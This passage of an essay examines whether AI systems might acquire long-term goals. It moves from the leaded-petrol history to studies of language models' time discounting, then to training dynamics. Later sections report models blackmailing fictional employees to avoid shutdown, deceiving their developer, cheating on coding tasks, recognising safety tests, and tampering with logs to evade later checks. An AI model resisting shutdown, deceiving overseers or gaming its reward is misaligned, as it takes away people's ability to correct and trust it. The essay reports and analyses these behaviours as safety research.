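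IHME has since moved much closer to their estimate, and now attributes 3.5 million deaths in 2023 to lead. Its researchers analysed data on more than 42,000 American adults and estimated how much lead had built up in their bones. Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally* reports that people with 10 micrograms of lead per gram of bone had a 16% higher risk of cardiovascular death than people with pre-industrial levels. At 25 micrograms, the risk was 41% higher.

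Even so, the Center for Global Development considers the causal evidence weaker for heart disease than for children's cognition. It counted eleven natural-experiment studies of whether lead lowers test scores, and found fewer on heart disease. People who have absorbed a lot of lead may also be poorer or breathe dirtier air, and researchers who only follow them over time have to separate those risks from the effect of lead.

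These death tolls cover lead from all sources, including battery recycling, cookware and paint as well as petrol. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana also estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019, when hardly any country still sold leaded petrol. Most of that loss must have come from other sources or from old lead in the soil. Petrol probably accounts for a larger share of the heart deaths than of the IQ loss, because many of the people now dying grew up when its use was at its peak. Air Quality News reports that past petrol use explains much of the long-term burden, and that the amount of lead in people's bones did not peak until about 2001.

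### How countries gave it up

Society eventually noticed the harm and stopped it, which is a reason for some optimism. People have caused many disasters, but so far the survivors have always been able to change course.

The change began when Clair Patterson, a geochemist trying to work out the age of the Earth, found lead contaminating everything in his laboratory, including his own hair. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the article before publication, recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, showed that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse at school.

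Health was only part of the reason for the phase-out. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases, and car makers planned to achieve them with catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it could support unleaded petrol without hurting its profits.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a separate rule on health grounds in 1972, arguing that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how hard it was to find scientists who would support the rule publicly. Ethyl sued over the final version, and three judges struck it down in 1974. In 1976 the full court reversed their decision and held that the EPA could act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm, which shifted the burden of proof as Henderson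 had asked half a century earlier.

The United States completed its ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. Some light aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

These bans stopped new lead from reaching the roads but couldn't undo the damage lead had already done. McFarland and colleagues project that Americans alive in 2030 will still be missing a combined 709 million IQ points. This total is falling mainly because the people who lost the most are dying.

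### What could be missing with AI

Leaded petrol did its damage slowly, which left time to respond. It lowered people's intelligence a little, but courts, universities and legislatures kept working. The slowness also helped to hide the harm for decades. An AI system that overreached on a short task might do its damage in hours, before any legislature could respond.

Patterson and Needleman did not depend on the lead industry, and they could collect ice, seawater and teeth without Ethyl's permission. Outsiders may need a company to give them access to its most advanced AI system before they can study it. If they also rely on AI to do the research, that AI may be much like the system they are investigating.

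The regulators were also stronger than the companies. Ethyl fought them with lawsuits and favourable research, but it could not keep lead in petrol once it had lost in court. GM's interest in catalytic converters was lucky and may not be repeated with AI, since the largest AI companies might all want to keep a harmful system running. Tetraethyl lead also could not resist being removed. If an AI system could resist and had a reason to, regulators would have to be stronger than both the system and the company that made it.

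## Language models given human tests of patience

A system that could resist removal would have more reason to try if it cared about what happened afterwards. Researchers have looked for signs of such concern in language models by offering them a choice psychologists offer people, between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. The results vary widely, from models that would hardly ever wait to models that would wait a year for a few extra dollars.

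### Early models that would not wait

*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages. In each question, the model chose between 1,000 "tokens" in a month and a larger number one to 36 months after that. The interest for waiting ranged from 5% to 200% a year. At 100%, for example, a model could have 1,000 tokens in one month or 2,000 in 13 months.

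GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time and GPT-4 only 16%. GPT-3.5 was no more likely to wait when the interest was higher, so no discount rate can describe its answers. GPT-4 responded to interest, but its discount rate was above 100% a year in every language. In English, with dollars instead of tokens, its rate was about 119%, compared with 4 to 30% in earlier experiments on people.

These figures depended heavily on how Goli and Singh asked. When they told GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision, it chose the later reward 34.5% of the time. Without that instruction, it chose it 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian.

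### Hyperbolic curves and a liking for power

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which a model would choose the two options equally often. If that sum was $1,250 for a one-year delay, a dollar in a year was worth 80 cents now to the model. They plotted these values against the delay and checked which discounting formula fitted better.

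The hyperbolic formula fitted GPT-4o closely, while the exponential one fitted poorly. The hyperbolic fit was also better for more capable models, as measured by a general knowledge test. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without a consistent curve from this analysis, so the trend applies only to the models that had one. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report a similar trend, in which larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences in general.

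Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models prefer outcomes that would give them power. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and becoming chief technology officer of Google. They used these choices to work out how highly each model ranked the outcomes. They then rated how much power each outcome would give an AI system, and whether that power was coercive, meaning it relied on physical force.

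The models showed a moderate preference for non-coercive power, which was about as strong in small models as in large ones. More capable models tended to rank coercive power low, although a few still ranked it high. The preference for non-coercive power is hard to interpret, because a senior job at Google brings money and interesting work as well as power, and the test did not separate them. Pikulina and Tergiman could isolate a taste for power in people because their participants gained nothing else by paying for it.

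In a further test, larger models showed more aversion to futures in which their strong preferences were reversed. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes. If the aversion did guide a model's actions, its choices would depend on outcomes beyond the current conversation, whatever its discount rate for money.

### The 27 questions

Ian Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models the questionnaire that Kirby had used with heroin patients. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, they report results for two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and for versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They also asked the Qwen models to answer as a heroin patient.

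| Respondent | Discount rate k (per day) | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | 244 days |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin patient | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Human heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days |

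By this measure, the models discount five to eight times less steeply than the human controls. Playing a heroin patient raised the Qwen models' k by a factor of about 1.6, close to the twofold difference between Kirby's two groups. But in this role they were still much more patient than people who did not use drugs.

The researchers then kept the immediate reward and the delay from each of the 27 questions and varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched from "now" to "later". Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions, and the median k at those points was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human controls' 0.013. Qwen3-8B switched on only 8 questions.

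Asking the models to reason first made some of the answers stranger. Qwen3-4B chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week. It had already turned down 85 dollars, saying that inflation might reduce its value. Playing a heroin patient, it explained why it would prefer 14 dollars today and then chose 280 dollars in 19 days. Qwen3-8B, in the same role, chose 54 dollars in 117 days over 54 dollars immediately because waiting "might help with impulse control". It also chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often mentioning recovery. It was playing a patient who was doing well in treatment, but Kirby's patients had not answered that way.

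### Choices with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues put 960 investment questions to each of 30 models. Every question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most also named a date, between one month and fifty years away, at which the result would count. If that date was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so it was the correct answer.

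Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the smaller Qwen model, chose the ten-year payment about half the time in these cases because it nearly always picked whichever option was presented first. The size of the reward made almost no difference. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing the useless ten-year payment 92% of the time when the result counted after five years. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were right every time or nearly every time.

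The Claude models almost never chose the ten-year payment when the date was less than ten years away, and nearly always did when it was exactly ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this as a simple cutoff rule rather than real reasoning about time. But a perfect reasoner would also switch at ten years, because that is when the larger payment arrives. Moving the payment to year seven would distinguish the two explanations. The evidence against the smaller Claude models is stronger, because their answers depended on the order of the options when the date was 20 or 50 years away, while Claude Opus 4.7's answers stayed consistent.

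Some questions gave no date, which left the models free to follow their own preference. On these questions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. This doesn't take much patience, since even the smallest of the later sums amounts to a return of over 18% a year. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average of 55% doesn't measure patience, because the model chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% when it came first.

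### Answers that look like interest calculations

Larger models give much steadier answers when they choose on someone else's behalf. In *EconEvals* (2025), which its researchers later extended to newer models, 16 models chose for a user between 100 dollars now and a larger sum after one month to five years. The discount rates that best fit their answers ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 5.3%. Newer models were generally more consistent, and giving the user any of 36 names had no significant effect.

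These rates are close to what a saver or investor might expect to earn, so the models may simply be comparing each offer with a normal return. They appear able to make that comparison, since nearly all of them applied the user's desired interest rate correctly at least 94% of the time when the researchers specified it.

The results of *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) show stronger signs of calculation. Erdem and Ashok asked seven models how much money in one year, and how much in ten years, would be as good as 100 dollars today. The median answers were 105 and 259 dollars. At 10% compound interest, 100 dollars grows to 259 dollars in ten years. The highest typical ten-year answer from any model was 310 dollars, which is what 100 dollars becomes at 12%.

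Erdem and Ashok compared the models with people in 53 countries and found the models more patient than almost every nation. People typically demand a higher yearly return for a short wait than for a long one. Across all the countries and models together, the median amounts demanded in place of 100 dollars now were 200 dollars after one year and 1,000 after ten, a return of 100% for the first year and about 26% a year over the decade. The models' median yearly return instead rose with the wait, from 5% for one year to 10% a year over ten.

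If models do calculate like this, their answers are weak evidence of how much they value the future. Interest rates cause the same problem in tests on people.

### Why the results disagree

Putting every result on the same scale removes part of the disagreement. The table shows how much more than 100 dollars each respondent would want in order to wait a year. The figures based on the questionnaire are extrapolations, because its longest delay is about six months.

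| Respondent | Extra money wanted for waiting a year |
|---|---|
| Kirby's human controls | 475% |
| GPT-4, tested by Goli and Singh | 119% |
| Qwen3-4B on the questionnaire | 91% |
| Claude and Gemini on the questionnaire | 58% |
| People in the experiments that Goli and Singh cite for dollars | 4 to 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *EconEvals* | 12% |
| GPT-5 in *EconEvals* | 5% |
| Median of the seven models tested by Erdem and Ashok | 5% |

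GPT-4 was much less patient than the people Goli and Singh compared it with, but much more patient than Kirby's controls. Whether a model is "more patient than humans" therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. Kirby asked about small sums. Ruggeri and colleagues asked about larger sums, and the people they tested were nearly as patient as the models in *EconEvals*.

How patient a model appears also depends on the wording of the question and the role it gives the model. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices over about 20 cents, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told the models to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini changed their answers by nearly as much as the test allowed. Both also became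 more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to think of it. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, which may be a habit rather than a firm preference.

Newer models can be just as sensitive to wording. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini, how much money would make up for a one-hour delay to an appointment, for users in 193 countries. This measures the price of an hour, not discounting. Mistral Large 3 gave varied answers to two versions of the question but, after another rewording, answered 25 dollars for every country, the scale's maximum. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers averaged 6.60 dollars in Europe and 2.30 in Africa. In two of the models, average income explained over 80% of the variation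 between countries, while a national patience score based on surveys of people never explained more than 30%.

Some models may have no orderly discounting to measure. A model that discounts in the ordinary sense should choose the later reward more often as the bonus for waiting grows and less often as the delay gets longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models in its test did not show this pattern, including several that reason before they answer. Qwen3-4B was among those with weak or irregular trends, although 89% of its answers to Kirby's questionnaire fitted a single discount rate.

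That questionnaire score may partly reflect memorization. Kirby's questions have been in print since 1999, and a model may have learned how people usually answer them. This could explain why Qwen3-4B looked patient and consistent on the original questions and erratic once the amounts changed. But the method for changing the amounts could also explain the erratic results, because it narrows the range after each answer, and a single odd answer can make it narrow to the wrong range.

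The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* offers some evidence that models do not simply recall published results. Like people, the models in the study were more patient about larger sums and treated gains differently from losses. Unlike people, they discounted exponentially and did not become more patient when sums included odd cents (the "decimal effect"). A model that was merely repeating published findings should presumably have matched people in these respects too. This argument is only moderately strong, since a model could easily have learned a famous effect and missed an obscure one. The exponential curves also conflict with the hyperbolic ones that Mazeika and colleagues found, so the shape of the curve probably varies with the model and the test.

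Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude all had a k of exactly 0.0016. The most likely explanation is that the questionnaire has only nine levels of k, so models with somewhat different preferences can easily get the same score. The three models had not reached the limit of the test, because the most patient score is ten times lower. They were also not comparing each offer with a savings account, because a respondent who did that at 5% interest would wait on all 27 questions and get the lowest possible k.

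### Changing a model's patience from the inside

Researchers can also look for time preference in a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 arranged periods of time in order, from seconds to centuries. The same model picked whichever investment came first, so it had information about time that it did not use in its choices.

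They then compared the activity behind short-term and long-term answers and added the difference back in while the model was running. At the best setting, this made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher. Pushing in one direction made the model's free-form advice more strategic, and pushing in the other made it focus on urgent problems. Pushing too hard made the text worse.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) extends this to questions about money. The paper derives the adjustment from general short-term and long-term answers and reports that it also changed the model's advice on whether a user should take money now or later, so the adjustment affects more than the kind of question it came from.

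Probably none of these adjustments affects only patience. Leng and Nguyen found in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* that pushing models towards taking risks also lowered their discount rates, while pushing them towards caution raised the rates. More cautious people, by contrast, tend to be more patient. A developer who tried to make a model careful could therefore also make it more short-sighted, at least in its answers to questions like these.

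### A hyperbolic curve does not make an agent far-sighted

A hyperbolic discount curve doesn't by itself show how much weight a model places on the future, because a hyperbolic discounter may value distant rewards far less than an exponential discounter with a lower rate. Mazeika and colleagues consider their hyperbolic curves highly significant because they think such curves show that larger models place considerable weight on the future. They report how well each formula fits but not the discount rate, k, which is needed to tell how much weight the models place on the future.

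Here is what 1,000 dollars at a later date is worth now to three different discounters:

| Discounter | 1,000 dollars in 5 years | 1,000 dollars in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 per day (human controls) | 40 dollars | 2 dollars |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.0016 per day (Claude and Gemini) | 255 dollars | 17 dollars |
| Exponential, 5% a year (roughly GPT-5) | 779 dollars | 7 dollars |

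The exponential discounter cares most about the future over five years, by a wide margin, but the more patient of the two hyperbolic discounters overtakes it over a century. The comparison over a century matters more for the fear that an AI system will plan for the distant future, but it is pure extrapolation, because Mazeika and colleagues tested delays of only up to five years, *EconEvals* did the same, and the questionnaire's delays are much shorter.

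### Answers and actions

Some of Kirby's participants received real money, and had to wait for it if they had chosen the later sum. A language model in these experiments receives no money and has nothing to spend it on. It also does not wait through the delay described in the question, and the next question can arrive a second later.

It is often unclear whose preferences the answers are supposed to show. Goli and Singh asked their models to act as survey participants, and began each conversation with a line in which the model had already agreed. In *EconEvals*, the models were choosing for a user. When Mazyaki and colleagues told DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini to answer as an AI, both gave patient answers, but that may only be how they portray an AI. The heroin patient example shows that models can adopt quite different attitudes to time on request.

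Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their actions show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) suggests that the two are also likely to differ in language models, because the models learn from human writing, which is full of the same inconsistency. Tests on subjects other than time have found such differences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven models whose choices about religion, animals, countries and policy were so consistent that a single ranking predicted about 94% of new choices. But the outcomes the models ranked highly did not work as incentives for their behaviour.

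*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict what they would do in the final round of several games, when no later rounds remained to plan for. Every model earned more for itself than its answers had predicted. If a model's answers can understate how far it pursues its own payoff, they could also misstate its patience.

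Mazeika and colleagues did find some evidence that the rankings carry over from forced choices to freer answers. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. But the models were still only saying what they would choose, and they gave up nothing by saying it.

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) came closer to observing patient behavior by placing models in a simulated job search, where a model can accept a wage offer or turn it down and wait for a better one. A patient job seeker should hold out for a higher wage, so the offers a model refuses indicate its discount rate even if nobody asks about time. In some cases, no consistent set of preferences could explain the models' choices. Steering the models also worked less reliably in the job search than in simple games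 about dividing money.

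## Whether training on human writing passes on human time horizons

Models' answers to questions about money don't show whether they have inherited a human goal horizon, because the answers vary so much with the wording of the question and the role the model is given. Another approach is to look at how a model is trained. Developers first train it to predict human writing, then turn it into an assistant and train it to complete tasks. Its horizon could change at each stage, and developers choose how to train it partly based on what customers will pay for.

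### What a model learns from predicting text

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and training adjusts it according to how good that one prediction was. The prediction can't change the rest of the passage, because a person has already written it. A model with a goal of raising its later scores would therefore gain nothing by trying to steer the text towards something easy to predict, such as endless repetition. So if pretraining gives the predictor a goal of its own, that goal probably concerns only the next token.

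The people a language model learns to imitate look much further ahead. To predict text well, the model has to be able to continue both a gambler's letter asking for a loan until Friday and the charter of a monastery whose founder wanted monks to pray for him forever. It learns to write as a bored teenager, a startup founder or a religious zealot, each with a different attitude to the future. A pretrained model therefore has no single human horizon. It can play characters with almost any horizon, and the one it ends up with depends on which characters later training brings out.

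Some of these characters are not human. In Isaac Asimov's novels, a robot called R. Daneel Olivaw secretly guides humanity for thousands of years. A model that learns from such stories how machines behave could pick up a time horizon that no living person has.

### Why writing is a biased record of what people do

People write down plans that they later abandon. For example, someone might write in her diary every month for eleven months that she will wait for 100 dollars, then take 50 instead and not write that down.

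Suppose 100 people decide to save for a house. Thirty succeed, and 24 of them write about it. The other 70 give up, and only 7 of them write about it. In the written accounts, 24 of 31 savers (77%) reach their goal, compared with 30% of all savers. A model trained on these accounts would imitate savers as more patient than they really are.

Published advice has the same bias, since hardly anyone advises readers to spend money they will need next month. Old documents have it too, because people preserve constitutions, scriptures and wills for centuries but throw away shopping lists.

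Other biases make people look less patient in writing than they are. A couple who save for eighteen years for a child's education may never write about it, while advertisements urging people to buy today are everywhere online. Novelists also like impulsive characters, because rash decisions create conflict. It is hard to say which biases are stronger overall. Writing is probably a better guide to what people admire and argue about than to how they spend ordinary days.

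People often write about addiction as a story of recovery, which may be why Qwen3-8B showed much more patience when role-playing a heroin patient than real heroin patients did.

Writing also includes fairly direct records of how people behave, such as bankruptcy statistics and psychology experiments. A capable model can learn from these that people are impatient, and can say so when asked. But this knowledge about people need not affect how the model acts as an assistant, just as a doctor can study gamblers without gambling herself.

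### The persona account

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that models get many of their motives from human writing. He is responding to a version of the argument about instrumental power-seeking, which holds that a model might learn to seek power everywhere if gaining power helps with many of its training tasks.

Amodei objects that this argument assumes a model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best. He writes that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motives, or personas, from pretraining. On this view, post-training mostly selects one or more of these personas rather than creating a new goal. It can also teach a model how to do its work, so the model does not have to derive its methods from its goals alone.

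If he is right, a model could inherit limits on its methods as well as its aims. A bookkeeper who wants the accounts to balance doesn't normally consider taking over the bank. She has learned how bookkeepers work, including that they go home when the accounts are finished. A model that learned the same role might stop where she would, even without a deadline.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the theory behind this more fully. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, talking to an AI assistant is roughly like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. In announcing the theory, Anthropic adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company would not know how to train an assistant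 that lacked it.

But a human-like character need not have a typical human time horizon. The Assistant character knows that it is an AI, so stories about patient machines may shape it as much as letters by real secretaries do. Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data. These could in principle include machines that finish a job and hand over control, though decades of science fiction could outweigh a few such examples.

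Amodei doesn't think inherited motives make models safe. He suggests that a model might pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction, and compares it to people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than the mastermind's goals. Such a model would seek power for its own sake. He also worries that stories about AI rebellions could lead a model to expect that it will rebel.

### How one trait can bring others with it

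An experiment at Anthropic suggests that training on short tasks can change a model's wider aims. According to Amodei, the researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. After cheating, Claude "decided" that it was a bad person and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by instead telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, to help them understand the environments. Claude could then cheat without taking on a bad character.

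According to persona-garden-patch's summary of the theory, the destructive behaviour included expressing a desire for world domination. In its explanation, cheating implied a malicious type of person, and training brought out that type's other traits. World domination is a very broad aim, and a character who wants it would probably want to keep it for a long time. Yet the training tasks were coding problems, and nobody had rewarded Claude for wanting to rule.

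A model might acquire its time horizon in the same way. If a developer rewards a model for extraordinary persistence on long projects, training might bring out a conscientious engineer, who wants the project to work, or a visionary founder, who wants to change the next century. Both would score well. This is only a guess, since the cheating experiment did not measure horizons, and a stated desire for world domination is much weaker evidence than an attempt at it. But the experiment counts against assuming that short tasks can only produce short-term aims.

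### Mowshowitz's objections

In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of attacking a straw man. He says the classic argument for AI risk never depended on a model with a single goal. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's best-known proponents, who says that a superintelligence that wants a hundred things would act much like one that wants only paperclips. Writers use the single goal because it is easier to explain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post thought the accusation was false and quoted Amodei's wording in his defence.

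For goal horizons, Yudkowsky's point is right but incomplete. The number of goals matters less than whether any of them extends far into the future. An agent with a hundred goals that all expire on Friday has no reason to gather power for Saturday, but it would have one if even one of those goals had no deadline. Most people have many aims for this week and a few for their grandchildren or their religion, so a model that inherited the full range of human motives would probably inherit some long-term ones.

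Mowshowitz also argues that power helps with any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and that it is especially useful to an agent that is unsure what it will ultimately want. He thinks an agent guided by virtues or rules would usually conclude that it, too, should become more powerful. This argument is less persuasive for an agent whose rules cover the means it may use, as the bookkeeper's do. Mowshowitz answers that an agent would have to be rather dumb to let such rules keep it from power altogether.

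His most important objection is that inherited psychology may not last. He sees the complexity of today's models as a way of coping with their limitations, and expects it to disappear as those limitations do. He thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and act more or less optimally, as people do in a field they have mastered.

Greater ability seems more likely to remove human inconsistency than human short-sightedness. A chess grandmaster has lost most of a beginner's bad habits at the board, but she may care no more than the beginner about what happens in a hundred years. Getting better at pursuing goals doesn't by itself change how far into the future those goals extend.

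Removing the inconsistency would still have some effect. Suppose an AI system learned the 4% yearly discounting in Laibson and colleagues' model of household finances, but not the extra weight on the present. It would give satisfaction thirty years away about 31% of its full weight, compared with 15% for a person in the model, and satisfaction a century away about 2% instead of 1%. The system would care twice as much about the future as the person, but its concern would still fade over a few decades.

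### How reinforcement learning could produce longer goals

Unlike training on human writing, reinforcement learning rewards results and does not directly reward resemblance to a person. *The Persona Selection Model* lists as an open question whether models will stay persona-like as developers do more reinforcement learning. A comment on the post points to *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which training for agency has much more effect once developers spend more computing power on it than on pretraining. The post's summary also leaves open whether a model could have a source of agency outside the Assistant character. If so, the Assistant might have a human time horizon while the system behind it did not.

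In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes two main routes to a beyond-episode goal. On one route, the goal develops independently of the model's understanding of training. A model scored on how many gold coins it gets might learn to want coins with no time limit, because a goal doesn't have one unless something adds it. Training would correct this if the model gave up coins now to get more after the episode, since its score would fall. But if the model never has a chance to make that trade, training won't correct the goal.

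On Carlsmith's other route, training produces the goal because the goal leads to good scores. Suppose a model has a goal for the distant future and understands that training could change it. The model then has a reason to score well, so that training doesn't change the goal. Many different goals would give it that reason, so training might produce any of them.

A 2022 discussion examines this second route. Ben Edelman and Boaz Barak had published an essay arguing that humans with short-term AI systems could compete with AI systems that had long-term goals. A commenter replied that even short-term training could produce long-term goals. The commenter argued that a very wide range of long-term goals would lead a model to score well, but very few short-term goals would, essentially only the goal of scoring well itself. Training could push towards either kind of goal, and the commenter called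 which one it reached "a messy empirical question". The commenter estimated about a 25% chance of a serious problem that resisted simple fixes and arrived soon enough to matter.

Edelman found this plausible but speculative. One of his replies is that training should usually favour a model whose goal is the score itself, because pursuing the score directly should be more efficient. Such a model can learn what works from all its past episodes, whereas a model with a distant aim has to work out during each episode that a good score serves that aim and how to get one. He also suggested that developers could penalise long-term goals directly if they could separate the part of a system that holds its goal from the part that pursues it. Current models have no such clear division.

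The counting argument doesn't settle much, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Edelman's efficiency argument seems stronger early in training, when a model reasons poorly. It weakens as models improve, since a capable model could infer almost immediately that a good score would protect its goal.

Edelman's last point was that long-term goals would have to arise "extremely consistently" to defeat the essay's argument. If only a few systems had them, people could use the rest to keep those few in check. But Amodei notes that developers across the industry use similar training methods and that many systems may derive from a small number of base models, so if one system goes wrong, others may go wrong in the same way.

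### When developers punish mistakes they find later

The same commenter described another way for horizons to grow, starting with a model that has only short-term goals. A company trains the model to write software, running each program and basing the reward on the logs and user reports from the first hour. This rewards good code, but also code that hides errors or fakes the reports.

Months later, the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the model not to do it. The model might learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that the company would discover later. In the second case, its goals have to include what happens months from now, so the company has created a longer-term goal by trying to fix a fault in a model it wanted for a short task.

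This can also happen if the company only chooses between models. Suppose it has 100 candidates, 95 of which care only about the first hour and tamper whenever they can. The other 5 have long-term goals and behave well to avoid discovery. Each round of checks exposes 80% of the tamperers, and the company discards them:

| Rounds of checks | Short-term tamperers left | Long-term systems left | Share with long-term goals |
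|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 1 | 19 | 5 | 21% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 87% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that no short-term systems are honest. If 10 of the 95 never tampered, they would survive every round, and after three rounds only about 32% of the remaining systems would have long-term goals. So the argument is worrying mainly if honesty is hard to produce.

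Edelman doubted that companies would let this happen. He compared a tampering AI to a dishonest employee or bad accounts, which harm the company that tolerates them, and he thought hiding every trace of tampering would be very hard even for a superhuman system. The commenter agreed that tampering would harm companies somewhat, but expected many of them to train away each visible problem and move on, especially if their competitors did. The commenter guessed there was a 40% chance of a significant tampering problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

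Companies may also lengthen horizons on purpose. Waiting a year to score each attempt would make training very slow, but a developer can give a provisional score immediately and correct it when the real results come in. A task might take an hour and its correction might arrive a year later. The episode, in Carlsmith's sense, then lasts a year, because training actively rewards the model for results that far ahead.

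A developer who wanted a model with short horizons could instead score its programs by reading the code and asking the model to explain its choices, without waiting to see how the programs perform. The model would then have less reason to care about later events or interfere with them. But reviewers would miss faults that would show up as soon as a program ran, and they would miss more as the model's abilities overtook theirs.

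### What recent experiments show

Amodei describes other tests in which models behaved as if they cared about the future. When researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same.

This looks like concern for what happens after the conversation, but there are at least two other explanations. A model might resist shutdown only to finish its current task, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot. It might also be imitating a threatened computer from a film. The motive would then come from human writing and need not include a real plan for the future. Repeating the test with the shutdown set for after the task is complete would help rule out the first explanation.

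In another experiment, Claude received training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. It then deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions, apparently because it believed it should oppose evil people. A moral cause like this can outlast any single task, so it is closer to a beyond-episode goal than cheating on a coding problem is. It also came from ideas about right and wrong that are common in human writing, and did not require the model to value power.

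Tests like these could also underestimate long-term aims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. A test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. A model with a long-term aim would have a particularly good reason to behave well in a test, since its developers might remove the aim if they discovered it.

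### What buyers want

The reassuring argument that Grace put forward depends on there being little demand for machines with goals a hundred years ahead. That assumption seems right, though incomplete. A company that buys an AI engineer wants working software, and can ask for something it can measure soon, such as a faster website. Its managers can handle long-term strategy themselves.

Even a customer with a longer plan may not need an AI system whose goals reach as far ahead. Suppose she wants to make a billion dollars legally by the end of next year. Carlsmith thinks she might be able to use a system that cares only about how she rates its next suggestion, as long as she can tell good suggestions from bad ones. The task would last more than a year, while the system's goal horizon might be a few minutes.

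Edelman was less sure that such a system would count as short-term. He thought it would be closer to a long-term agent if its reward depended on the predicted long-term results of its plans. The answer depends largely on whose prediction determines the reward. A system whose goal is to impress the customer today has a short horizon, even if it uses a thirty-year forecast to do so, but it may also give an impressive forecast instead of an accurate one.

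Some buyers will want AI systems with longer-term goals. Shareholders often can't tell this year whether a chief executive's decisions are good, so they pay her partly in shares that she can't sell for several years, to lengthen her horizon. If companies put AI systems in charge of whole divisions or drug research programmes, they will have the same difficulty judging the work, and the same reason to want a manager with long-term goals.

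Demand for AI systems with long-term goals extends to years or perhaps a couple of decades, and rarely to a century. Goals on that scale can still be dangerous, as Mao's fifteen-year plan to overtake Britain was. Buyers pay for performance and can't inspect a model's goals. If two models do this year's work equally well and one also has goals for the year 3000, they will sell for the same price. Developers therefore have little reason to create very long-term goals deliberately, but weak demand won't remove those that arise by accident.

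### Which human limits could carry over

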